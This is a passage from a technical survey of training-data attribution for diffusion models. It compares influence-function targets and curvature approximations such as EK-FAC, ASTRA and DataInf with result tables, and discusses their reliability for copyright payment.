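*Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024, not the group that developed DMin) offers a different explanation. The loss compares each model's prediction with the true noise, so a change in loss doesn't directly measure how far apart two models' predictions are. Suppose the true noise at one position is 1, the original model predicts 1.3, and the model retrained without some image predicts 0.7. The squared error is 0.09 for both models, even though their predictions differ by 0.6. The squared norm of the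 prediction, however, falls from 1.69 to 0.49.

To test this, Lin and colleagues generated 60 images, retrained the model without 1,000 randomly chosen training images, and generated the 60 again. The distance between the old and new versions correlated at 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. This is good evidence, though from a small sample, that the loss is a weak measure of how much an image changes. But it doesn't solve the puzzle, because the LDS in the table measures changes in the loss, and D-TRAK predicted those better too.

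Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that D-TRAK's changes were tuned directly to raise the LDS and have no theoretical motivation. They also note that replacing the loss changes the curvature, because TRAK builds its curvature matrix from the gradients of whatever function it differentiates. Using the correct loss with a curvature approximation that does not depend on the true noise, they predicted changes in the loss better than D-TRAK did in every setting they tried. D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK may therefore come partly from the change in curvature rather than from the quantity it measures.

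Tuning to the LDS can't fully explain D-TRAK's advantage, because D-TRAK also did better in a test that doesn't use the LDS. When Zheng and colleagues deleted each method's 1,000 top-ranked images and retrained, the median distance between the original and the regenerated image was 8.97 for D-TRAK and 5.90 for TRAK. The objection matters more at full scale, because choosing a function by its LDS requires retraining the model many times. For a commercial model, one has to assume that a choice made on a few thousand small pictures carries over.

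### Comparing two models' predictions

The diffusion attribution score (DAS) of Lin and colleagues measures directly how far the noise prediction moves. With $\theta_{\setminus i}$ for the parameters of a model retrained without training image $i$, the quantity to estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)-\epsilon_{\theta_{\setminus i}}(\hat x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

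This approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. It can also detect changes that the squared norm misses. If the predictions at two positions change from (1.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 1.3), the squared norm stays at 2.18, but the squared difference between the old and new predictions is 0.72.

Liu and colleagues derive almost the same quantity in a different way with TID (Training-data Influence via score Discrepancy). The score here is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images with respect to the noisy image, not an attribution score. It points towards more probable images, and the sampler follows it at every step, so training data can change the output mainly by changing the score near the query. TID's target is the expected squared difference between the scores of the original and retrained models, evaluated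 on noisy versions of the query. For a model that predicts noise, the score is the predicted noise times a negative factor that depends only on the timestep, so the target reduces to the one in DAS with different weights. TID's definition has the advantage of also covering flow-matching models such as i1.

Neither group retrains anything to compute these differences. They assume that the output changes linearly with the parameters and estimate the parameter shift with one step of Newton's method. TID's formula, with its per-timestep weights dropped, is

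$$\tau(z_i,\hat z)\approx\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\left(g(\hat z)^\top G^{-1}g(z_i)\right)^2\right]$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the sum of all the numbers in the network's output, and $G$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over training images and noise draws. Apart from a constant, the sum is the same as the average that Zheng and colleagues had tried without any justification. Summing also gives back some of what the definition gained. In the example with two positions, the sum of the predictions is 2 before and after, so the score as computed would miss the change that its own definition was able to detect.

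TID squares its result, so it shows how strongly a training image affected the query but not whether it helped or hindered. DAS has the same limitation. An image that pushed the model away from the query can rank as high as one that pushed it closer, which would be a problem if the ranking decided who gets paid. The missing sign may matter less in practice, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing groups of training images mostly raises the loss on a generated image, while influence functions predict far too often that the loss will fall.

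Liu and colleagues changed one part of TID at a time on CIFAR-10. For each version, they removed the top 2 per cent of training images for every query, retrained, regenerated the queries from the same starting noise, and compared the results with those from random removal. The test score is 0.5 if the two sets of changes look no different and 1 if they separate perfectly.

| Version of TID | Test score | Change |
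|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.835 | |
| Squared norm as target | 0.814 | −2.5% |
| Denoising loss as target | 0.757 | −9.3% |
| Independent noise draws | 0.758 | −9.2% |
| Gradient magnitudes kept | 0.783 | −6.2% |

Since 0.5 is chance level, a fall from 0.835 to 0.757 removes almost a quarter of the method's advantage over random removal. The difference between the summed output and the squared norm is smaller than the standard error of the full method's score, 0.027, and could be due to chance. The loss again does clearly worse than the alternatives, this time in a different group's test based on images rather than losses. However, CIFAR-10 images are tiny and the model used no prompts, so the size of the effect in a text-to-image model is uncertain.

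### Which noise levels, and whose noise

Every target in this section is averaged over noise draws, and some targets need more draws than others. In the D-TRAK experiments, going from 100 to 1,000 timesteps raised the LDS by more than a quarter when the target was the loss, but by only 6 per cent when it was the squared norm. At 50 or 100 draws per image, sampling error still reduces the accuracy of attributions that use the loss.

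It also matters which timesteps the average includes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that using the training loss in the influence function predicted changes in the ELBO better than using the ELBO itself. To find out why, they split both into the losses at single timesteps. The loss at a noisier timestep predicted changes at a cleaner one well, in some cases significantly better than the loss at the cleaner timestep itself. This fits the weights given earlier, because the ELBO puts most of its weight on the cleanest timesteps. The researchers give no explanation, and treat the finding as a sign that influence functions are limited in predicting the numerical change in a loss. When only a few draws are possible, the finding is a reason not to use most of them on nearly clean images.

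Methods also differ in whether the query and the training image receive the same noise. Most draw noise independently for each. TID fixes 32 noise levels, each with one noise array, and uses these 32 draws for every query and training image. Independent draws might pair a query at timestep 800 with a training image at timestep 50, and the gradients of two similar images could then point in unrelated directions.

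Each gradient can be written as a part that depends only on the draw, $u(t,\epsilon)$, plus a part that also depends on the image. If every image receives the same draw, the product of the two $u$ parts is the same for every training image, so it doesn't affect their ranking. With independent draws, the product varies randomly between training images and changes the ranking for reasons unrelated to their content. Averaging over more draws would also reduce this error, but sharing draws does so without extra computation.

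This is consistent with the finding about noisier timesteps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues changed the timestep of the measured quantity but still averaged the training gradients over all timesteps. Liu and colleagues' independent-draws test removed the match between the query's and the training image's gradients.

The last row of TID's table concerns gradient length. Gradients are much longer at some noise levels than at others, and without a correction these levels dominate the average (TracIn has the same bias). Length also varies between images at the same noise level, partly because some are harder to denoise. TID therefore builds each layer's gradient from vectors that it first rescales to length 1. This discards information relevant to estimating the effect of removing an image, since an image with a larger gradient changes the parameters more. The better test score is a reason to rescale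 when ranking images, but the resulting values no longer estimate the size of the effect.

### Guidance

Text-to-image systems usually generate with classifier-free guidance, in which the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)+s\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\right]$$

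Here $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. Zheng and colleagues generated their paintings at a scale of 7.5, and Lin and colleagues also used guidance for theirs. But the loss, the ELBO, the squared norm, DAS and TID are all defined on a single unguided prediction, so they describe a different process from the one that made the picture.

Suppose that removing a training image shifts the prediction with the prompt by a small amount $\delta$ and leaves the prediction without the prompt unchanged. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction then shifts by $7.5\,\delta$. If both predictions shift by $\delta$, the guided one shifts only by $\delta$. A target based only on the prediction with the prompt changes by the same amount in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether the model learned what the prompt's words mean from that image or something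 about pictures in general. DAS or TID could use the guided prediction instead, which would add computation only for the query, a tiny part of the total.

### One concept, one region

Among the methods discussed here, Concept-TRAK makes the most direct use of guidance, though for a different purpose. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, want to attribute one element of a picture. If a model draws Pikachu in pencil, the owner of the character cares about Pikachu, but whole-image methods tend to return other pencil drawings. The method takes the full prompt $c$, "pencil drawing of Pikachu", and a prompt $c_-$ without the concept, "pencil drawing". It defines

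$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert\text{sg}\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)+\lambda\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c_-)\right)\right]-\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

where sg means that the program treats the bracket as a constant when it differentiates. The gradient is then $-2\lambda\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c_-)\right)^\top\nabla_\theta\epsilon_\theta(x_t;c)$. It has the same form as the gradients of the loss and of D-TRAK, but the vector in front is now the difference that the word "Pikachu" makes to the prediction.

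Park and colleagues also replace the loss on the training images, and obtain noisy latents by running a deterministic sampler backwards from each image, which removes the random draws. They tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with invented words, each defined by a few example pictures that the method had to find among 100,000 others. On 48 test images, TRAK with the ordinary loss put 4 per cent of the example pictures in its top ten. The concept target raised this to 26 per cent, the new training loss to 34, the deterministic latents to 56, and rescaling the gradients at each timestep to 96. Rescaling gave the largest gain, and it is the same kind of correction for gradient length that helped TID. But the model's parameters stayed frozen while it learned the words, so the example pictures never trained the network whose gradients the method compares. The test therefore shows that the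 method can find pictures of the right thing, but it doesn't show whether the method can predict the effect of removing them from the training set.

A small experiment with coloured shapes shows why one ranking per image may not be enough. Park and colleagues trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate a red triangle. D-TRAK and DAS returned only blue triangles. Concept-TRAK ranked the training images separately for shape and colour, and its top ten were right 80 and 90 per cent of the time respectively. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (October 2026), in which D-TRAK found the right colour almost every time and nearly always missed the shape. In both experiments, D-TRAK's single ranking matched one property and almost entirely missed the other, though the property it matched was different.

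CADT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, compares internal activations instead of differentiating with respect to the model's parameters. It feeds the same noisy latent through the network with a target prompt and with a reference prompt, and records how the activations differ at several layers. It then tracks how the strength and direction of this difference change over the denoising steps, and ranks training images by how closely their sequence of changes matches the query's. For the red triangle, 92 per cent of its top ten images were correct for shape and 94 per cent for colour. The timesteps from 300 to 100 gave the most useful signal. These come later in the generation than the steps in which Georgiev's horse took shape, so there may be no single best range of noise levels.

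Most of the tests of CADT, too, only check whether the retrieved images contain the right thing. One test comes closer to measuring influence. Some animal pictures were labelled as plants before training, and each method was then used to find the training images that had influenced a generated plant. The mislabelled animals had shaped what the model learned about plants, even though they don't look like plants. Over the top 50 images, CADT found them with 34 per cent precision and D-TRAK with 26 per cent, though D-TRAK was slightly ahead for the top-ranked image.

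The simplest way to attribute one region of a generated image is to compute the denoising error only in that region. Georgiev and colleagues drew masks by hand around single objects in generated scenes and ignored the error outside them. In the examples they show, the top training images matched the object inside the mask. This method still returns whole training images. Nguyen, Le Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, also locate the influential part of each training image. They trained a detector on a large synthetic dataset in which the correct regions were known, and report that it traces generated content more accurately than existing methods. Its accuracy on a real model depends on how closely the synthetic examples resemble the way that model learned from its own data.

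## Approximating the inverse Hessian

The influence-function formula places the inverse Hessian between the query's gradient and the gradient of each training image. For Stable Diffusion v1.4, that matrix would take up about 3 exabytes, so every practical method avoids building it. Some methods iteratively approximate only the product of the inverse Hessian and one query's gradient. Others replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to store and invert.

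### Solving for one query at a time

Write $v$ for the gradient of the measured quantity at the query. The formula uses $u=H^{-1}v$, the vector that satisfies $Hu=v$. Given $u$, scoring a training image takes one dot product with that image's gradient. A program can multiply $H$ by a vector without computing $H$ itself, by taking the dot product of the gradient of the training loss with the vector and differentiating the result. This takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient. The program can therefore start from a guess for $u$, measure how far $Hu$ is from $v$, and correct the guess.

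Conjugate gradient, the textbook method for such equations, works well when the products are exact, but an exact product takes a pass over the whole training set. With the noisy products that come from small random batches, it struggles. Koh and Liang used LiSSA, which tolerates the noise:

$$u_{k+1}=u_k+\alpha\left[v-(\tilde H_k+\lambda I)\,u_k\right]$$

Here $\tilde H_k$ is the curvature on the current batch, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $\lambda$ is the damping, a small constant added to the diagonal. Repeating the step sums a Neumann series, the matrix version of $1/h=1+(1-h)+(1-h)^2+\dots$. For $h=0.5$, the series $1+0.5+0.25+\dots$ approaches $1/0.5=2$.

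The series converges slowly where the loss is nearly flat. The iteration diverges if the step size $\alpha$ exceeds roughly one divided by the largest curvature. In a direction with a thousandth of that curvature, each step therefore closes only 0.1 per cent of the remaining gap, and closing 90 per cent of the initial gap takes about 2,300 steps. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, say that a good answer may take thousands of steps. They also show that stopping after $J$ steps has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, which mostly distorts the flat directions. Those directions matter, since in their tests on two small image classifiers the LDS fell markedly when only the strongly curved directions were kept.

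Each query needs its own solve because $v$ is that query's gradient, although a thousand queries can share one sweep over the training gradients. If a solve takes 2,000 steps with 64 noisy images each, it uses about 50 minutes of GPU time at the 23.2 milliseconds per evaluation measured for DAS. The price of a generated image buys three minutes of GPU time.

### Two curvature matrices for the same loss

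Replacing the Hessian with a structured matrix moves most of the work to a single computation that serves every query. The usual starting point is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). For one noise draw, let $r=\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon$ be the prediction error and $J$ the derivative of the network's output, with one row per output number and one column per parameter. Differentiating the squared error twice gives

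$$\nabla_\theta^2\lVert r\rVert^2=2J^\top J+2\sum_k r_k\,\nabla_\theta^2\,\epsilon_{\theta,k}$$

The GGN keeps the first term and drops the second:

$$G=\mathbb{E}\left[2J^\top J\right]$$

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so a little damping always makes it invertible. The dropped term would be zero if the network were linear in its parameters or if its errors were zero. A diffusion model always makes errors, because many combinations of image and noise produce the same noisy latent. But if the model predicts the average of the possible noise arrays, its errors cancel and the dropped term averages to zero. How close that average is to zero for a real model depends on how well the model has trained.

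Strictly, a loss has more than one GGN. One splits the loss into an inner function, which the approximation treats as linear, and a convex outer function, whose curvature it keeps. Splitting at the network's output gives the matrix $G$ above, the model-output GGN. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that earlier attribution work on diffusion models had in effect used another split, with $\exp(-\ell)$ as the inner function and the negative logarithm as the outer one. The result is the empirical Fisher:

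$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,z_n)\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta,z_n)^\top$$

The empirical Fisher is convenient because it is built from gradients that the method needs anyway. It equals the Hessian only if $\exp(-\ell)$ is linear in the parameters, which is a stricter condition than the network being linear.

In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, the Hessian and the model-output GGN are both 1. At the best fit the gradients are 2, 1, 0 and −3, so the empirical Fisher is the mean of their squares, 3.5, and using it would shrink every influence estimate by a factor of 3.5. If the data were 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 instead, the Hessian would still be 1, but the empirical Fisher would fall to 0.007 and inflate the estimates by a factor of 150. This happens because the empirical Fisher depends on the size of the errors as well as the curvature. With one parameter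 this changes only the scale of the scores, but with many parameters it can also change the ranking.

Computing $G$ directly would require all of $J$, which for Stable Diffusion v1.4 has about 16,000 rows, one per number in the latent. Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid this by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the model's own prediction and computing the gradient of the squared error against the resulting target. Averaged over many such targets, the outer product of this gradient with itself approaches $G$ up to a constant factor. Each gradient takes about as much compute as an ordinary backward pass.

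### K-FAC and EK-FAC, layer by layer

The GGN is as large as the Hessian, so it needs further approximation. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) first sets the curvature between layers to zero. This leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

A block is still enormous. A linear layer with a 1280×1280 weight matrix has 1,638,400 parameters, so its block has 2.7 trillion entries and takes 10.7 TB at single precision. K-FAC reduces it by using the form of the layer's gradient, $ba^\top$, with $a$ again for the layer's input and $b$ for the output derivative. The exact block is an average of Kronecker products. (The Kronecker product $X\otimes Y$ replaces each entry of $X$ with that entry times the whole of $Y$.) K-FAC replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

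$$G_{\text{layer}}=\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\otimes bb^\top\right]\approx\mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right]\otimes\mathbb{E}\left[bb^\top\right]=S_a\otimes S_b$$

Both $S_a$ and $S_b$ are 1280×1280, so storing the layer's curvature now takes 3.3 million numbers, or 13 MB. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so multiplying the query's gradient for this layer, arranged as a matrix $V$, by the inverse curvature means computing $S_b^{-1}VS_a^{-1}$. Inverting the two small matrices takes about 4 billion operations, compared with roughly $4\times10^{18}$ for the full block.

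The swap is exact if the inputs and the output derivatives are independent, which they generally aren't. Suppose a layer has one input $a$ and one output with derivative $b$, and $a^2$ and $b^2$ are both 4 for one image and both 0 for another. The true curvature is the average of 16 and 0, which is 8, while K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4. If $a^2$ were 4 only for the first image and $b^2$ were 4 only for the second, with the other values 0, the true curvature would be 0, and K-FAC would still give 4.

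EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, repairs part of this error. It finds the eigenvectors $U_a$ and $U_b$ of the two small matrices and uses them to rotate every gradient, $\tilde g=U_b^\top(ba^\top)U_a$. It then measures the average square of each entry of $\tilde g$ and stores these values in a matrix $D$. The product with the inverse becomes

$$U_b\left[\frac{U_b^\top V\,U_a}{D+\lambda}\right]U_a^\top$$

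where the division is entry by entry. In the example with one input and one output, EK-FAC would recover the correct values, 8 and 0. For the 1280×1280 layer, $D$ adds 1.6 million numbers, or 6.6 MB, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that measuring it takes one more pass over the data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that EK-FAC is at least as close to the true block as K-FAC, by the sum of squared differences between entries. However, EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, so it corrects how strongly the loss curves along each direction without correcting the directions themselves.

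### Convolutions and attention

Linear layers are easier to handle because they apply their weights once per input. A convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its gradient is a sum over positions, $\sum_m b_ma_m^\top$. The outer product of this sum with itself contains terms that pair every position with every other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare two ways of simplifying it. K-FAC-expand ignores these pairs and treats each position as a separate example. K-FAC-reduce sums the inputs and the output derivatives separately over all positions, then treats the two sums as a single example. For a diffusion model's loss, K-FAC-expand gives the exact layer blocks if the network is linear, and it predicted changes in loss noticeably better than K-FAC-reduce in their tests.

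Convolutions need much more memory. A 3×3 convolution with 1,280 input and output channels reads patches of 9 × 1,280 = 11,520 numbers, so $S_a$ has 133 million entries and takes 531 MB, nine times as much as the layer's weights.

An attention layer's parameters are in the linear maps that turn each token into queries, keys and values. The tokens share these maps as the positions in an image share a convolution's weights, so the same formulas apply. Treating the maps as separate blocks ignores interactions between the query and key maps. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training data behind components of language models, puts these two maps in one block. Both take the same input in those models, so they share one $S_a$. The same would work for self-attention in an image model, but not directly for cross-attention, where the queries come from the image and the keys from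 the prompt.

### Which approximation does the most damage

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) measured the loss of accuracy at each step from the Hessian to K-FAC. To make the exact Hessian feasible to compute, it used tiny networks and 1,797 8×8-pixel images of handwritten digits. Even so, each setting took about 5,000 retrainings. More accurate curvature consistently gave a higher LDS. The table shows each step's share of the total increase in curvature error and the total drop in LDS for an eight-layer network.

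| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS drop, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS drop, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to GGN | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| GGN to separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Going from EK-FAC to K-FAC causes a large share of the error at both stages, and one extra pass over the data avoids it. The first row is more worrying for large models because, early in training, replacing the Hessian with the GGN accounts for most of the drop in LDS, even though it adds little to the measured error. A web-scale model that uses most images only a few times may resemble the network at 10 epochs more than the one at 1,000. The experiment can't show whether it does, because the networks had no convolutions or attention, and Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not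 transfer to larger models.

### Refining the EK-FAC answer

An iterative solver can make its answer as accurate as the user is willing to pay for, while the error of EK-FAC is fixed. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in a method called ASTRA, which uses the EK-FAC matrix $P$ to rescale each correction:

$$u_{k+1}=u_k+\alpha\,(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[v-(\tilde G_k+\lambda I)\,u_k\right]$$

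Here $\tilde G_k$ is the GGN on one batch, and $\tilde\lambda$ is the damping for $P$. If $u_0=0$, $\alpha=1$ and the two damping values are equal, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps remove the errors from EK-FAC's simplifications. Dividing by the approximate curvature enlarges the corrections in flat directions, where LiSSA is slowest. The method usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

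The improvement was largest for a small convolutional classifier trained on CIFAR-10. With scores averaged over several separately trained models, ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions with EK-FAC. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues attribute EK-FAC's weakness there to the extra assumptions it makes for convolutions, such as that derivatives at different positions are uncorrelated. Stable Diffusion v1.4 also contains many convolutions, so ASTRA might improve attribution for it too, but the experiments covered only classifiers, regression models and a small language model. The solve also has to run for every query. With 64 noisy images per step, 200 steps would take about 5 minutes at the DAS rate, and that much computation would still cost more than the price of an image.

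### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues took a different approach in *DataInf* (2023), partly because they doubted that K-FAC would apply to general network architectures. They start from the empirical Fisher and swap the sum and the inverse. With $g_n$ for the gradient of training image $n$:

$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_ng_n^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\left(g_ng_n^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n\frac{g_ng_n^\top}{\lambda+\lVert g_n\rVert^2}\right)$$

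The inverse for a single gradient has a closed form, so the calculation reduces to dot products between gradients and requires no iteration or matrix inversion.

The swap has no general justification, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it heuristic. In the four-number example with a damping of 1, the correct inverse of the damped empirical Fisher is 1/4.5, or 0.22, but the swapped version gives 0.45. The eigenvalues of the matrix subtracted from $I$ add up to less than 1, however many parameters there are. The swapped version can therefore shrink at most one direction by more than half, and with many parameters it leaves nearly all the others as they would be with no curvature.

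*LoRIF* (2026) notes that the experiments in *DataInf* focused on models tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a pretrained model's weights and trains only a pair of narrow matrices for each chosen layer. This makes the gradients far shorter, but they can still take a lot of storage. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), which applies DataInf to a language-model task, one gradient has 42 million numbers and takes 160 MB. Influence computed on LoRA weights can trace a picture only to the fine-tuning images, not to the original training set, because the original images shaped weights that LoRA leaves frozen.

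### The cost of K-FAC on a real diffusion model

Mlodozeniec and colleagues ran EK-FAC on a diffusion model with 38 million parameters, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. With 250 noise draws per image, computing the curvature approximation took 35 hours on one A100. Computing the training gradients and comparing them with 200 queries took under 6 hours more. TRAK took about 15 hours for the same images and draws, so the better curvature approximation made attribution take almost three times as long.

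The inverse curvature matrices took up 1.57 GB. At four bytes per number, that is about ten numbers per parameter, as expected for a network with many 3×3 convolutions. At the same ratio, the matrices for Stable Diffusion v1.4 would take up about 35 GB, which fits on one 80 GB GPU.

The time needed to build the factors $S_a$, $S_b$ and $D$ need not grow with the training set, because they are averages over training images and a developer could estimate them from a random sample. If 50,000 images with 250 draws each were enough for Stable Diffusion v1.4 too, and time rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the job would take about 33 days on one A100, compared with at least 15 GPU-years for the gradients of LAION-400M. With K-FAC, the inverse Hessian is therefore no longer the most compute-intensive step at web scale, though it is hard to check whether such a sample would be large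 enough.

### Accuracy and damping

EK-FAC improved the predictions considerably. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared it with TRAK and D-TRAK on CIFAR-10, on its two-class subset, and on 50,000 training images from ArtBench, a dataset of 60,000 artworks. The table gives the LDS, multiplied by 100, for predicting the loss on generated images. The first number in each cell is for the best damping value they found, and the number in brackets is for a default value.

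| Method | CIFAR, two classes | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 10.3 (1.3) | 8.9 (5.2) | 9.8 (7.5) |
| D-TRAK | 20.9 (0.1) | 15.4 (0.9) | 13.8 (1.0) |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 26.7 (26.2) | 22.6 (20.4) | 16.9 (16.0) |
| One model retrained on each subset | 50.3 | 41.2 | 21.3 |

The last row shows how well a single real retraining predicts the average of several others. Even this scores far below 100 because training is random, so EK-FAC's 16.9 on ArtBench is closer to the practical limit than a comparison with 100 suggests.

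The numbers in brackets may matter more than the best scores. Damping replaces the inverse curvature $1/s$ in each direction with $1/(s+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.001$, the multiplier hardly changes for a direction of curvature 1, but it falls from a million to about a thousand for a direction of curvature 0.000001. Very heavy damping makes all the multipliers nearly equal, so the score becomes a plain dot product of gradients, while very light damping lets errors in the flattest directions dominate.

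The researchers found the best value by measuring the LDS at many settings, which requires retraining the model on many subsets of the training data. The developer of a commercial model would have to guess. EK-FAC works reasonably well at any sufficiently small value, but at their default values, D-TRAK's score drops to almost nothing and TRAK loses between a quarter and nearly nine tenths of its score.

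One likely reason is the low rank of the empirical Fisher. TRAK builds it from one gradient per image, compressed to 32,768 numbers. With the 5,000 images of the two-class set, the matrix has curvature in at most 5,000 directions, and the damping alone determines the weight of the other 27,768 or more. The K-FAC factors also use every position and noise draw separately, so they avoid this problem even when computed from the empirical Fisher. Rank can't be the whole explanation, because D-TRAK also fails at its default setting on the full 50,000 images.

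### The disagreement over the empirical Fisher

Two groups compared the model-output GGN with what both call the empirical Fisher and reached opposite conclusions. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, using K-FAC on the two-class benchmark, found that the model-output GGN predicted changes in loss slightly better. When Liu and colleagues replaced the curvature in TID with a sampled GGN, their test score on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.1 per cent, from 0.835 to 0.792.

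The two groups used quite different tests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used the LDS, which depends on the scores of all the images. Liu and colleagues deleted the top-ranked images and compared pictures, so only the top of the ranking mattered. The networks also differed, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues combined convolutions with attention, while Liu and colleagues used a transformer. The drop of 0.043 is also not large compared with the standard error of 0.027 on TID's score.

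The two groups also appear to mean different matrices by "empirical Fisher". Mlodozeniec and colleagues build theirs from gradients of the loss, which contain the prediction error. By Liu and colleagues' formula, TID's matrix is built from gradients of the network's summed output, so it does not contain the error. If the sum is treated as the output of a model trained with squared error, this matrix is, up to a constant, that model's GGN. The sampled GGN that Liu and colleagues tried as a replacement is computed for the full output, which has thousands of values, so it approximates a different matrix.

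On this reading, each group did best with the curvature that matched the function it was differentiating, and neither result supports the loss-based empirical Fisher. There is good reason to use the model-output GGN when predicting changes in the loss, but TID should keep the matrix that comes with it. A direct test would run each matrix with each target on the same retrained models.

### Whether the formula itself holds

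A better curvature estimate helps only if the influence-function formula describes what retraining does. The formula assumes a convex loss and a model at its minimum, and a diffusion model violates both assumptions. Basu, Pope and Feizi argued in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) that the estimates break down in deep networks. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of that study, the estimates can disagree with the results of removing one example and retraining, and they are sensitive to the network's depth, the regularisation and the choice of query. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) cites the same study as evidence that influence functions computed with iterative solvers are not necessarily accurate for larger models.

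Later work attributes part of this failure to the test, because the randomness of retraining can outweigh the effect of removing one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, a 2025 study cited by Hong and colleagues, traces much of the error to this randomness. The solver may also contribute to the failure. With more accurate products, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, even though their networks also violated the assumptions.

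Bae, Ng and colleagues gave a more fundamental reply in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022). They argued that the formula, as people use it in practice, answers a different question from the one about retraining. For a diffusion model with parameters $\theta_s$ at the end of training, the question becomes

$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\theta_s}\rVert^2\right]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2-\varepsilon\,\ell(\theta,z_j)$$

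The first term keeps the predictions on noisy training images close to those of the trained model, and the second keeps the parameters close. The third increases the loss on image $z_j$. When $\varepsilon=0$, the solution is $\theta_s$, wherever training stopped. The second derivative of the first two terms at $\theta_s$ is exactly $G+\lambda I$, so as $\varepsilon$ increases from zero, the solution initially moves at the rate $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta_s,z_j)$. This is the influence function with a damped GGN, and the derivation does not require the loss to be convex or the optimisation to have converged.

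The reply explains why the damped GGN often works better than the theory of retraining would suggest. But it describes a small adjustment to a finished model, while a copyright dispute is usually about what the model would have been if it had been trained without the image. How close these two models are has to be tested by experiment.

For diffusion models, influence functions can wrongly predict whether removing training images will raise or lower the loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues retrained on random halves of the data and recorded the change in loss on 50 generated images, which led to the earlier finding that removing images mostly raises the loss. On the two-class set, the losses at timesteps 1, 50 and 100 rose every time, but the influence functions predicted rises and falls about equally often.

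This even split follows from the formula. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients add up to zero, so the influence estimates of all training images do too. In the four-number example they are −1, −0.5, 0 and 1.5. If the estimate for removing one half of the data is a rise of 0.2, the estimate for removing the other half must be a fall of 0.2. But removing either half leaves the model with less to learn from, and the loss on a generated image can rise both times. Improving the Hessian can't fix this, because the error comes from adding up linear estimates. The error doesn't show up in the LDS either, since an equal rise in the loss of every retrained model leaves the ranks unchanged.

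The predicted changes were also too large, whereas earlier work on groups of examples in supervised learning had found that influence functions underestimate the effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from their approximation of the curvature or from the tendency of diffusion models to learn nearly the same distribution from different subsets of the data.

They also tried halving the weight of the selected images in the training loss instead of removing them. A linear estimate should be more accurate for this smaller change, but the predictions did not improve. At timesteps up to 200, influence functions failed completely to predict changes in the loss, and using the loss at a noisier timestep as a substitute gave stronger correlations, but with the wrong sign. The size of the change is therefore not the only problem. For now, an influence score can help identify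 the images that mattered most to a query, but its sign does not reliably show whether an image helped or harmed, and its size is a poor basis for dividing a payment.

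## Using TracIn: checkpoints, timesteps and gradient size

TracIn needs no curvature matrices, damping value or converged model, and Garima and colleagues give this simplicity as a main reason to use it. However, it needs checkpoints from training, which publishers seldom release, and each checkpoint requires its own pass over the corpus.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, even when they have access to several. This single-checkpoint version of TracIn is also called GradDot.

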